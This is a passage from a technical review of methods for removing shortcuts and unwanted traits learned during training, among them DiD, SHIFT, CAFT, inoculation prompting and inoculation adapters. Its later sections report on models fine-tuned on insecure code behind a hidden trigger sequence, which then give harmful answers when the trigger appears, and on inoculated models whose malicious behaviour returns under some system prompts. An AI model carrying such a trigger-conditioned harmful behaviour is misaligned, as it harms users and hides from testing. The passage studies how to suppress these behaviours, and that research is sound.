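In common benchmarks, every example has a biased feature, so the prevalence is 1. In the bird photographs, for instance, every background is either land or water, and both predict the label. At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for gender and skateboards in a large collection of internet photographs, and 0.15 for race in a dataset of criminal risk scores.

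Low prevalence causes trouble because the biased model reads the whole input. If only 8% of reviews contain "#", the other 92% teach the biased model to recognise positive and negative wording. It then does well on these neutral reviews too, and the method mistakes them for biased ones. One widely used method, Learning from Failure, weights each example by

L_b / (L_b + L_d),

where L_b and L_d are the losses of the biased and the debiased model. If the biased model has a loss of 0.05 on a neutral review and the debiased model has a loss of 0.45, the weight is only 0.1. The debiased model thus loses the examples from which it could best have learned the task.

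Kuang and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, varying how many of the ten colours predicted a digit and how strongly. The table shows average accuracy on balanced test data, with the last column showing results when their repair, Debias in Destruction (DiD), is added.

| Colours that predict a digit | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With DiD |
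|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, 98% of the time | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| One, 98% of the time | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| All ten, 50% of the time | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

Learning from Failure helped only in the first row, which resembles the benchmarks. In the last row, where there was no bias to correct, it lowered performance by 24 points. A developer who applies such a method without knowing whether the data are biased may therefore make the model considerably worse.

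DiD damages the task-relevant part of each input used to train the biased model. It cuts images into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the shape of a digit but keeps the background colour. For text, it shuffles the words. The biased model then can't easily learn the task from neutral examples. The debiased model trains on intact inputs.

Shuffling reintroduces a hypothesis about the feature, because it assumes that the shortcut does not depend on word order. This assumption holds for "#", negation words and word overlap, but fails for a shortcut based on syntax or on the order of two phrases. Shuffling resembles the CBOW biased model of He and colleagues, which also discards word order. Text classifiers use more than word order, and a shuffled film review still contains "brilliant" or "boring", so the biased model can learn a good deal about sentiment.

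On text, Kuang and colleagues combined DiD with Just Train Twice. For the online comments, worst-group accuracy was 50.9% with ordinary training, 59.5% with Just Train Twice and 65.9% with DiD added. On MNLI the figures were 76.4%, 73.0% and 75.7%, so both versions did worse than ordinary training. Liu and colleagues had originally found that Just Train Twice improved accuracy on MNLI by almost five points. It scored about 73% in both studies, but ordinary training scored only 67.9% in theirs. Whether the method helps on MNLI therefore seems to depend on how good the baseline is.

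The argument about prevalence convincingly explains how these methods fail, and the experiments with digits support it directly. The claim that real biases are usually rare rests on a handful of datasets. Measuring prevalence also requires someone to choose which feature to count, so a dataset with a low prevalence of gender bias may have other biases that nobody measured.

### Masking influential words

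*DBR* (divergence-based regularisation) selects the words for its biased model separately in each text. It first trains an ordinary classifier and finds the most influential tokens using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction. The more confident the biased model is when given only these tokens, the more likely DBR is to mask them. Finally, it trains the debiased model with an added penalty on the difference between its predictions for the original and masked text.

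This approach treats influential words as suspicious if they are enough to predict the label, but such words are often relevant. *DBR* acknowledges this with the example of "excellent" in a film review. Masking the words only some of the time reduces the damage but doesn't distinguish relevant words from spurious ones.

With BERT, the method raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6% without lowering it on MNLI. On the Quora challenge data, it raised accuracy from 33.5% to 41.8%. Reweighting reached 57.4% but lost more accuracy on ordinary data. The biases in these tests occurred naturally, but all of them were well known.

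Masking has a potential advantage over the methods that depend on errors because it creates altered examples. Even if "#" is a perfect predictor, the penalty discourages the debiased model from changing its answer when "#" is masked. But a mask in first position can become a new marker, like the placeholder "[removed]", and a model that treats the mask and "#" alike avoids the penalty while still using the shortcut.

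### Projecting the gradient

Projection can also act on training updates rather than representations. *EDGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes two gradients at each step. One is the ordinary gradient, and the other multiplies each example's contribution by p^q, where p is the model's current probability for the correct label and q is a constant, so examples that the model already gets right count for more. EDGE takes the direction halfway between the two gradients as the useful part. It treats the component of the second gradient perpendicular to this direction as bias and subtracts a multiple of it from the ordinary gradient.

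The method needs no separate biased model and works with LoRA, but it still assumes that what the model learns easily is spurious, and that the useful and spurious parts of the gradient are orthogonal.

In the main controlled test, the researchers appended "!!" to SNLI hypotheses. In one setting, they did this for 22.5% of entailment examples and 2.5% of the others. In the second, according to their formula, "!!" was equally common for all labels and so carried no information about the label. Each cell gives accuracy for ordinary LoRA training, then for EDGE.

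| Model | "!!" in training | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Predicts entailment | 81.2% → 83.5% | 73.5% → 77.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | Uninformative | 83.2% → 84.3% | 78.6% → 79.2% |
| GPT-2 | Predicts entailment | 71.8% → 73.1% | 64.2% → 65.0% |
| GPT-2 | Uninformative | 74.0% → 75.0% | 69.3% → 70.6% |

For RoBERTa, the worst group improved much more when the marker was predictive, so EDGE probably reduced reliance on it. For GPT-2, the worst group improved slightly more when there was no shortcut to remove, which suggests that EDGE helps training in general. EDGE also brought only a modest gain on a bias that nobody planted, raising accuracy on HANS from 58.5% to 60.0% after training on SNLI.

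### Generating the hypotheses automatically

A program can also suggest possible biases for a person to check, instead of correcting for an unnamed one. B2T, a method for image classifiers, looks for keywords that describe a biased model's misclassified images better than its correctly classified ones. It flags a keyword if the classifier is also less accurate on images that match the keyword. In the CelebA photographs, for example, "actor" should stand out among the misclassified blond people, because most blond people in the data are women. Kuang and colleagues used B2T in a further experiment, where DiD made this keyword stand out slightly more. But the experiment already treated gender as the correct answer, so it doesn't establish how often such a search finds a bias that nobody suspected.

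A language model could similarly propose candidates for text, or label every review with the concepts it mentions. This could supply the outside knowledge needed to tell "#" from "brilliant". The developer could then use the suggestion as an ordinary hypothesised bias, and would have to assume that the language model proposes the right feature instead of assuming that the shortcut is easy to learn. A model that only labels topics and other meaningful concepts would miss "#", because the symbol has no meaning in the review. A model that sees the raw text along with the labels is more likely to find "#", but simple counts of which tokens occur with which label would find it too.

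A fair test of such a system would require one person to hide a shortcut in the data and another to run the search without knowing what it was. Planting "!!" and then checking for it measures whether a method can correct a shortcut, but the choice of settings and test groups may already depend on knowing the shortcut.

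## Both approaches tested on the same shortcut

Most of the experiments so far tested either projection or training against a bias, each on its own data. A few studies allow a closer comparison because they try different remedies on the same shortcut. The shortcuts are negation words and word overlap in MNLI, gender in biographies, and unwanted patterns in the fine-tuning data of current language models.

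### Adding counterexamples to MNLI

In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) asked whether ideas from gender debiasing also work on the lexical biases in MNLI. They studied two of these biases, one linking the words "not", "no", "any", "never" and "anything" to the label "contradiction", and the other linking word overlap to "entailment". Their classifier was a recurrent network that turned each sentence into one vector and compared the two vectors only at the end.

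Each bias has a balanced test set of 1,100 MNLI pairs. In the set for contradiction words, every hypothesis contains one of the five words, but only half of the pairs are contradictions. In the set for overlap, the premise and hypothesis of every pair share many words, but only half of the pairs are entailments. The hard half of each set is the pairs where the bias suggests the wrong label. The network labelled 45.7% of the hard half correctly for contradiction words and 59.4% for overlap.

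The obvious remedy for an identified bias is to add counterexamples to the training data. Zhou and Bansal tried this in two ways, by repeating real training pairs that go against the bias and by creating synthetic ones as in the negation stress test, with phrases such as "and false is not true" appended to hypotheses. For contradiction words, the table gives accuracy on the hard half of the balanced set and on the non-contradiction pairs in an extended version of that stress test.

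| Test and added examples | None added | 500 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set, real pairs | 45.7% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 47.9% |
| Balanced set, synthetic pairs | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 47.1% |
| Stress test, real pairs | 38.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| Stress test, synthetic pairs | 38.7% | 65.8% | 68.3% | 68.4% |

Training on 500 synthetic pairs raised the network's accuracy on the stress test by 27 points but had no effect on its accuracy on natural sentences with the same words. The network had learned to ignore the appended phrases but still treated "not" as a sign of contradiction elsewhere. The same training raised BERT's accuracy from 41.9% to 81.9% on the stress test, but only from 71.2% to 71.9% on the hard half of the balanced set. A developer who tests a remedy on examples made by the same program as the training examples can therefore badly overestimate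 how well it works.

Repeating real pairs helped a little more on natural sentences, but the gain had stopped growing by 20,000 additions. This is unsurprising because repetition gives existing exceptions more weight without adding new sentences. For overlap, real pairs raised accuracy on the hard half from 59.4% to 64.7%.

### Removing the label from the embeddings

In the second remedy, Zhou and Bansal tried to remove the association between each word and an NLI label, much as gender debiasing aims to remove gender from word embeddings.

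They did this by gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training. A small additional network learns to predict the label of the sentence pair from the embedding of a single word. Training reverses this network's gradient before passing it to the embeddings, so the embeddings change in ways that make the prediction harder. The main classifier trains on the same embeddings at the same time.

This variant worked best of the three, but it hardly helped. For contradiction words, accuracy on the hard half rose from 45.3% to 49.5%, but accuracy on the whole balanced set fell slightly, so the main effect was that the network answered "contradiction" less often. For overlap, accuracy on the hard half fell from 58.5% to 56.2%. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by 2.2 points.

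Zhou and Bansal attribute the failure on overlap to the bias arising where the classifier compares the two sentences. If "lawyer" occurs in both, it has the same embedding in both, however debiasing has changed it. The classifier can therefore detect overlap as long as different words keep different embeddings. Projection leaves a single symbol detectable for the same reason.

They conclude that lexical bias differs from gender bias, which they believe can be effectively reduced by changing the embeddings. But Gonen and Goldberg had found that gender remains easy to recover from debiased embeddings, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. The experiment also doesn't test the projection used in hard debiasing. Gradient reversal is an adversarial method, like those that left a classifier partly dependent on negation in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

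### Projecting away from a bag-of-words model

The third remedy leaves the embeddings alone and uses a biased model. It relies on HEX projection, a method from image classification, and works as follows:

1. A bag-of-words model reads both sentences without information about word order and produces a vector u_bow. The main model reads them in order and produces u_main.
2. A final network f computes outputs from both vectors together, F_A = f(u_bow, u_main), and from the bag of words alone, F_G = f(u_bow, 0).
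3. A projection removes from F_A whatever lies in the space spanned by F_G:

 F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ) F_A.

4. Training minimises the classification loss of F_L plus a smaller multiple of the loss of F_G.
5. At test time, the network uses f(0, u_main), without the bag-of-words model and without the projection.

If each row of these matrices holds the outputs for one example in a training batch, step 3 uses linear regression to predict F_A from F_G across the batch and keeps the residuals. HEX therefore combines elements of both approaches. It uses a projection, as concept erasure does, but gets the subspace from the outputs of a biased model that the developer discards after training, as in residual fitting.

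The next table compares it with the best variant of gradient reversal. The two experiments had slightly different baselines.

| Training | MNLI | Contradiction words, whole set | Contradiction words, hard half | Overlap, whole set | Overlap, hard half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for gradient reversal | 70.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 75.4% | 58.5% |
| Gradient reversal on embeddings | 67.8% | 70.3% | 49.5% | 73.9% | 56.2% |
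| Baseline for HEX | 69.8% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| HEX with a bag of words | 68.4% | 72.6% | 56.3% | 75.1% | 69.3% |

HEX raised accuracy on both hard halves by about ten points and lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.4 points. Projection can therefore help against a shortcut in text when its subspace comes from a biased model instead of a list of concept words. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the subspace's source, because HEX also acts later in the network than gradient reversal and by a different mechanism.

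The gain for overlap is also smaller than it seems. The two halves of each test set are the same size, so we can calculate accuracy on the easy half. For overlap, it fell from 93.2% to 80.9%, which is more than the hard half gained, so much of the improvement on the hard half came from the model answering "entailment" less often. For contradiction words, accuracy on the easy half fell from 95.3% to 88.9%, and accuracy on the whole set rose by about two points.

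Zhou and Bansal present HEX as a way to debias a model without knowing the biases in advance. But HEX still relies on the hypothesis that shortcuts are what a model can learn without word order. CBOW and the shuffled inputs of DiD rely on the same hypothesis, so HEX would miss the same shortcuts. Zhou and Bansal also used some knowledge of the biases when they tuned the settings on stress tests for negation and overlap.

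They did not apply HEX to BERT, because BERT compares the sentences throughout its layers and has no single vector of the kind their method regularises. Without any debiasing, BERT scored 71.2% and 87.0% on the two hard halves, well above the recurrent network with HEX. As with residual fitting, using a better pretrained model improved accuracy more than the debiasing method did.

### Biographies in which gender and profession always agree

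MNLI contains exceptions to its biases, but the training set in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) has none. It includes only male professors and female nurses, taken from the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

No method that uses only the training data can reliably solve this problem. Suppose another developer wants to classify people by gender and happens to collect the same biographies, with the same labels except that "nurse" now reads "woman". A training algorithm that uses only texts and labels will produce the same classifier for both developers, and that classifier can't be right for both on the balanced set. As with any shortcut that has no exceptions in the training data, neither reweighting this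 data nor fitting LEACE on it helps.

What the classifier learns then depends on which feature is easier to use. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's profession in 61.9% of cases and their gender in 87.4%, so it had mostly learned gender.

### Ablating features that a person considers irrelevant

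Their remedy, SHIFT, adds the missing information through a person who reads what the classifier uses. It relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector inside a language model as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned collection:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x).

Each direction vᵢ is called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. The term b is the same for all inputs, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as female pronouns.

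SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training data would change if one set each feature's activation to zero, and keep the features with the largest effect.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the activations of the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

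Step 1 produced 67 features. To interpret them, the researchers looked at the passages in a large general corpus where each feature was most active, and at the words whose predicted probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession. They used no labelled biographies beyond the biased training set.

Step 3 resembles projection but is more selective. Projection removes each vector's whole component along vᵢ, whereas SHIFT subtracts only fᵢ(x)vᵢ, the part the autoencoder attributes to the feature, so a vector is unchanged where the feature is inactive.

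The table shows accuracy on the balanced set, where the groups are the four combinations of gender and profession. A classifier that ignores gender should have an accuracy of about 50% for gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
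| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining performed about as well as training on balanced data. Selecting features by the person's judgement worked at least as well as selecting them with the balanced set's gender labels. The researchers could not run SHIFT on individual neurons because hardly any were interpretable.

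Retraining after the ablation reduced the influence of gender a little further, even though gender still predicted every training label. This was probably because the ablation had weakened the traces of gender so much that profession was now easier to use. In the experiment by Belrose and colleagues, retraining after LEACE brought back most of the gender gap.

### Deleting the gendered words

In a 2025 follow-up experiment, researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained a linear probe on the first layer of the same language model, without using autoencoders. The probe scored 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% for the worst group, practically the same as SHIFT with retraining.

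Other results from the follow-up suggest that SHIFT had itself worked largely by removing words. Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the embedding layer, where the vectors represent individual tokens. Ablating all 55 features gave 88.5% accuracy. Ablating only the ten embedding features gave 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group, while ablating only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group.

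The deletion result depends on the choice of layer. With a probe on the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues had used, deleting the words gave an accuracy of only 86.5%. Both figures come from the balanced set, so a developer who had only the biased set could not have used them to choose a layer. Deletion is much simpler than SHIFT, but it has not been shown to be more accurate.

Deletion had worked less well for De-Arteaga and colleagues, but their classifiers had to distinguish 28 occupations, some of them similar. Professors and nurses do such different work that, once the strongest cues to gender are deleted, a classifier can tell them apart with little use of the weaker ones.

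One of SHIFT's creators accepted the main criticism in a public reply, but distinguished showing that a method works as intended from showing that it does better than simpler methods. The biographies still show the first, because retraining could have recovered the shortcut from what the ablation left behind and did not, but they no longer show the second. He also conceded that SHIFT may have succeeded only because, on this task, it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it might fail wherever deletion fails. He considered the evidence against this very weak and thought that only tests on other tasks could settle it.

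According to the reply, SHIFT also has the advantage that it can reveal a shortcut nobody has noticed. A developer must already suspect gender to delete gendered words, but with SHIFT needs only to recognise gender as irrelevant when it appears in a list of features. In the film-review example, a feature active only on "#" would stand out in the same way, provided the autoencoder has learned one. The biographies did not test this advantage, because the researchers had planted the correlation themselves.

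SHIFT and deletion both succeed because a person contributes the knowledge that "she" is not part of a nurse's qualifications, which can't be learned from the biased data. The person can contribute this knowledge by choosing words or by choosing features, but having it matters more than which of the two they choose.

### Projection during fine-tuning

With current language models, the unwanted pattern is often a behaviour that the model picks up from fine-tuning data along with the intended one. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies projection to this problem. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe its steps:

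1. Fine-tune the model once and record how its internal vectors change.
2. Find the main directions of change, either as principal components or as features of a sparse autoencoder.
3. Have a person or another model read the texts that activate each direction most, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again while projecting these directions out of its internal vectors at several layers.
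5. Remove the projection after training.

Step 4 replaces each internal vector h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the selected directions. The deleted component can't influence the output during training, so the gradient doesn't push the later layers to start using it. Unlike methods that project a finished representation, this one aims to influence what the model learns rather than what it can represent, and the finished model still contains the concept.

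Like SHIFT, CAFT looks for candidates automatically and leaves the decision to a reader. The developer doesn't have to guess the shortcut beforehand but must recognise it in step 3. Because CAFT uses projection, the model can still learn the shortcut from other directions that carry the same information. The previous results suggest that such directions often exist for a single symbol such as "#".

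### Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting in 2025. In the training prompts, the developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction at test time. The method does not edit the model's internal vectors.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a shortcut in sentiment analysis. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt listed the topics the review mentioned, such as food or service. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this correlation. One inoculation prompt was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

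Over at least ten training runs, the best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the effect doesn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing. The method also did better than all the baselines when food was the misleading topic and the prompts listed no topics.

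This is notable because every review in the training data that mentioned ambiance had a high rating, just as every nurse in the biographies was a woman. The instruction supplied the information missing from the data, and the model had already learned enough about sentiment to use it.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a simple model of why this works. Let T be the strength of the unwanted trait. Suppose the training data reward a level T*, and the untrained model shows a level T_prompt when it receives the inoculation prompt. After training with the prompt, the trait without the prompt changes by

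k · (T* − T_prompt),

where k measures how well the effects of training carry over from one prompt to the other. As an invented example, let T be the number of points that the model adds to a review merely for mentioning ambiance. The training data reward an addition of 2 points, the untrained model adds none of its own accord, and k is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to add 2 points. If the inoculation prompt already makes it add 1.5, training has to supply only the remaining 0.5, and that is all the model adds at test time.

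The prompt thus has the same role as the biased model in residual fitting. It accounts for part of the training labels, the model learns the rest, and the developer then discards the prompt. The prompt can also cause overcorrection, much as an overconfident biased model does. If it made the model add 2.5 points, training would teach the model to subtract half a point.

The formula predicts that a prompt works better the more strongly it brings out the shortcut before training. On the restaurant reviews, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the shortcut and how well it worked was 0.90, probably partly because the calculation included both relevant and irrelevant prompts. In the other settings where the researchers could measure it, including flattery in mathematics and toxicity in online debates, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. The researchers measured how strongly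 a prompt brings out the shortcut by comparing accuracy on reviews where the shortcut gives the right answer with accuracy on reviews where it gives the wrong one, so choosing a prompt this way requires test data for the shortcut.

An instruction can also suppress traits it was not meant to suppress. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 mini was trained on responses that were both empathetic and playful, with an inoculation prompt that asked for playful ones. The model learned neither trait, plausibly because playful responses also tend to be empathetic. Residual fitting causes a similar loss when its bag-of-words model learns part of the task.

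### A trigger that the developer cannot name

The most relevant test of a symbol-level shortcut comes from the other group. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code. The user's request contained a special character sequence in all the insecure examples and in none of the secure ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions that contained the sequence, but behaved normally otherwise.

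An inoculation prompt that quoted the sequence greatly weakened the sequence's effect, and so did one that said only that the model was malicious when the request contained "an unusual token". Prompts that described malice or unusual behaviour without mentioning a trigger were much less effective.

The developer therefore doesn't need to know the symbol, only that there may be one and what it might do. Most biased models require a narrower hypothesis. The result may not transfer to "#", because "#" is a common token and the experiment concerned harmful answers instead of a class label. On the restaurant reviews, Wichers and colleagues found that specific instructions worked better than vague ones. But if a developer can write "reviews that begin with # are positive", deleting the "#" is easier and more reliable than using that instruction.

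### What the 2026 comparisons found

Riché and colleagues compared CAFT and inoculation prompting in nine fine-tuning experiments with models from five families. In each, the training data combined a desired trait, such as answering in French, with an undesired one, such as flattery, hate speech or dangerous advice. None of the undesired traits was a shortcut to a class label, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

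On average, inoculation prompting offered a better balance than CAFT between suppressing the undesired trait and keeping the desired one. But the confidence intervals were wide, and the experimental setup somewhat favoured prompting. In four of the nine experiments, the researchers reported the best of up to three inoculation prompts, while CAFT had a single configuration. They also changed CAFT by taking the directions from a model trained only on the undesired trait.

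The methods ranked differently in three experiments where a prompt could not bring out the undesired trait. For example, a model trained to refuse hate speech still refuses when given an inoculation prompt to produce it, so the prompt doesn't account for anything in the training data. In these experiments, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, and CAFT did slightly better. An instruction about a shortcut should fail in the same way if the model can't follow it.

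More seriously, the unwanted behaviour can persist under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", still gave harmful answers under some harmless system prompts. Riché and colleagues found that even prompts negating the instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring the behaviour back.

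Inoculation can thus make the behaviour depend on the prompt. The restaurant experiment may show the same effect. When Wichers and colleagues gave the inoculated model the instruction about ambiance at test time, it relied more on ambiance than a model trained without the instruction did. A developer who tests only with a neutral prompt would miss this.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves part of the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. The model first learns about a new token from specially written documents, and the prompts in the later, risky fine-tuning contain that token. This reduced misalignment on average, but less than ordinary inoculation prompting did.

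Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a small set of additional weights, an inoculation adapter. They train this adapter on data that show only the undesired trait, then freeze it and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the inoculation adapter. These are nearly the same steps as in residual fitting, with the frozen adapter as the biased model. The main difference is that the frozen adapter changes the model's internal computation instead of adding to its output scores.

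The basic version of this method suppressed the undesired trait more strongly than inoculation prompting on average and left far fewer hidden triggers, but it preserved less of the desired trait. It worked in all three experiments where prompts could not bring out the trait. In one, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not produce on request. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

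The method still depended on a correct hypothesis about the undesired trait. An adapter with random weights gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait brought some improvement in several experiments, but suppressed the undesired trait significantly less than one trained on that trait.
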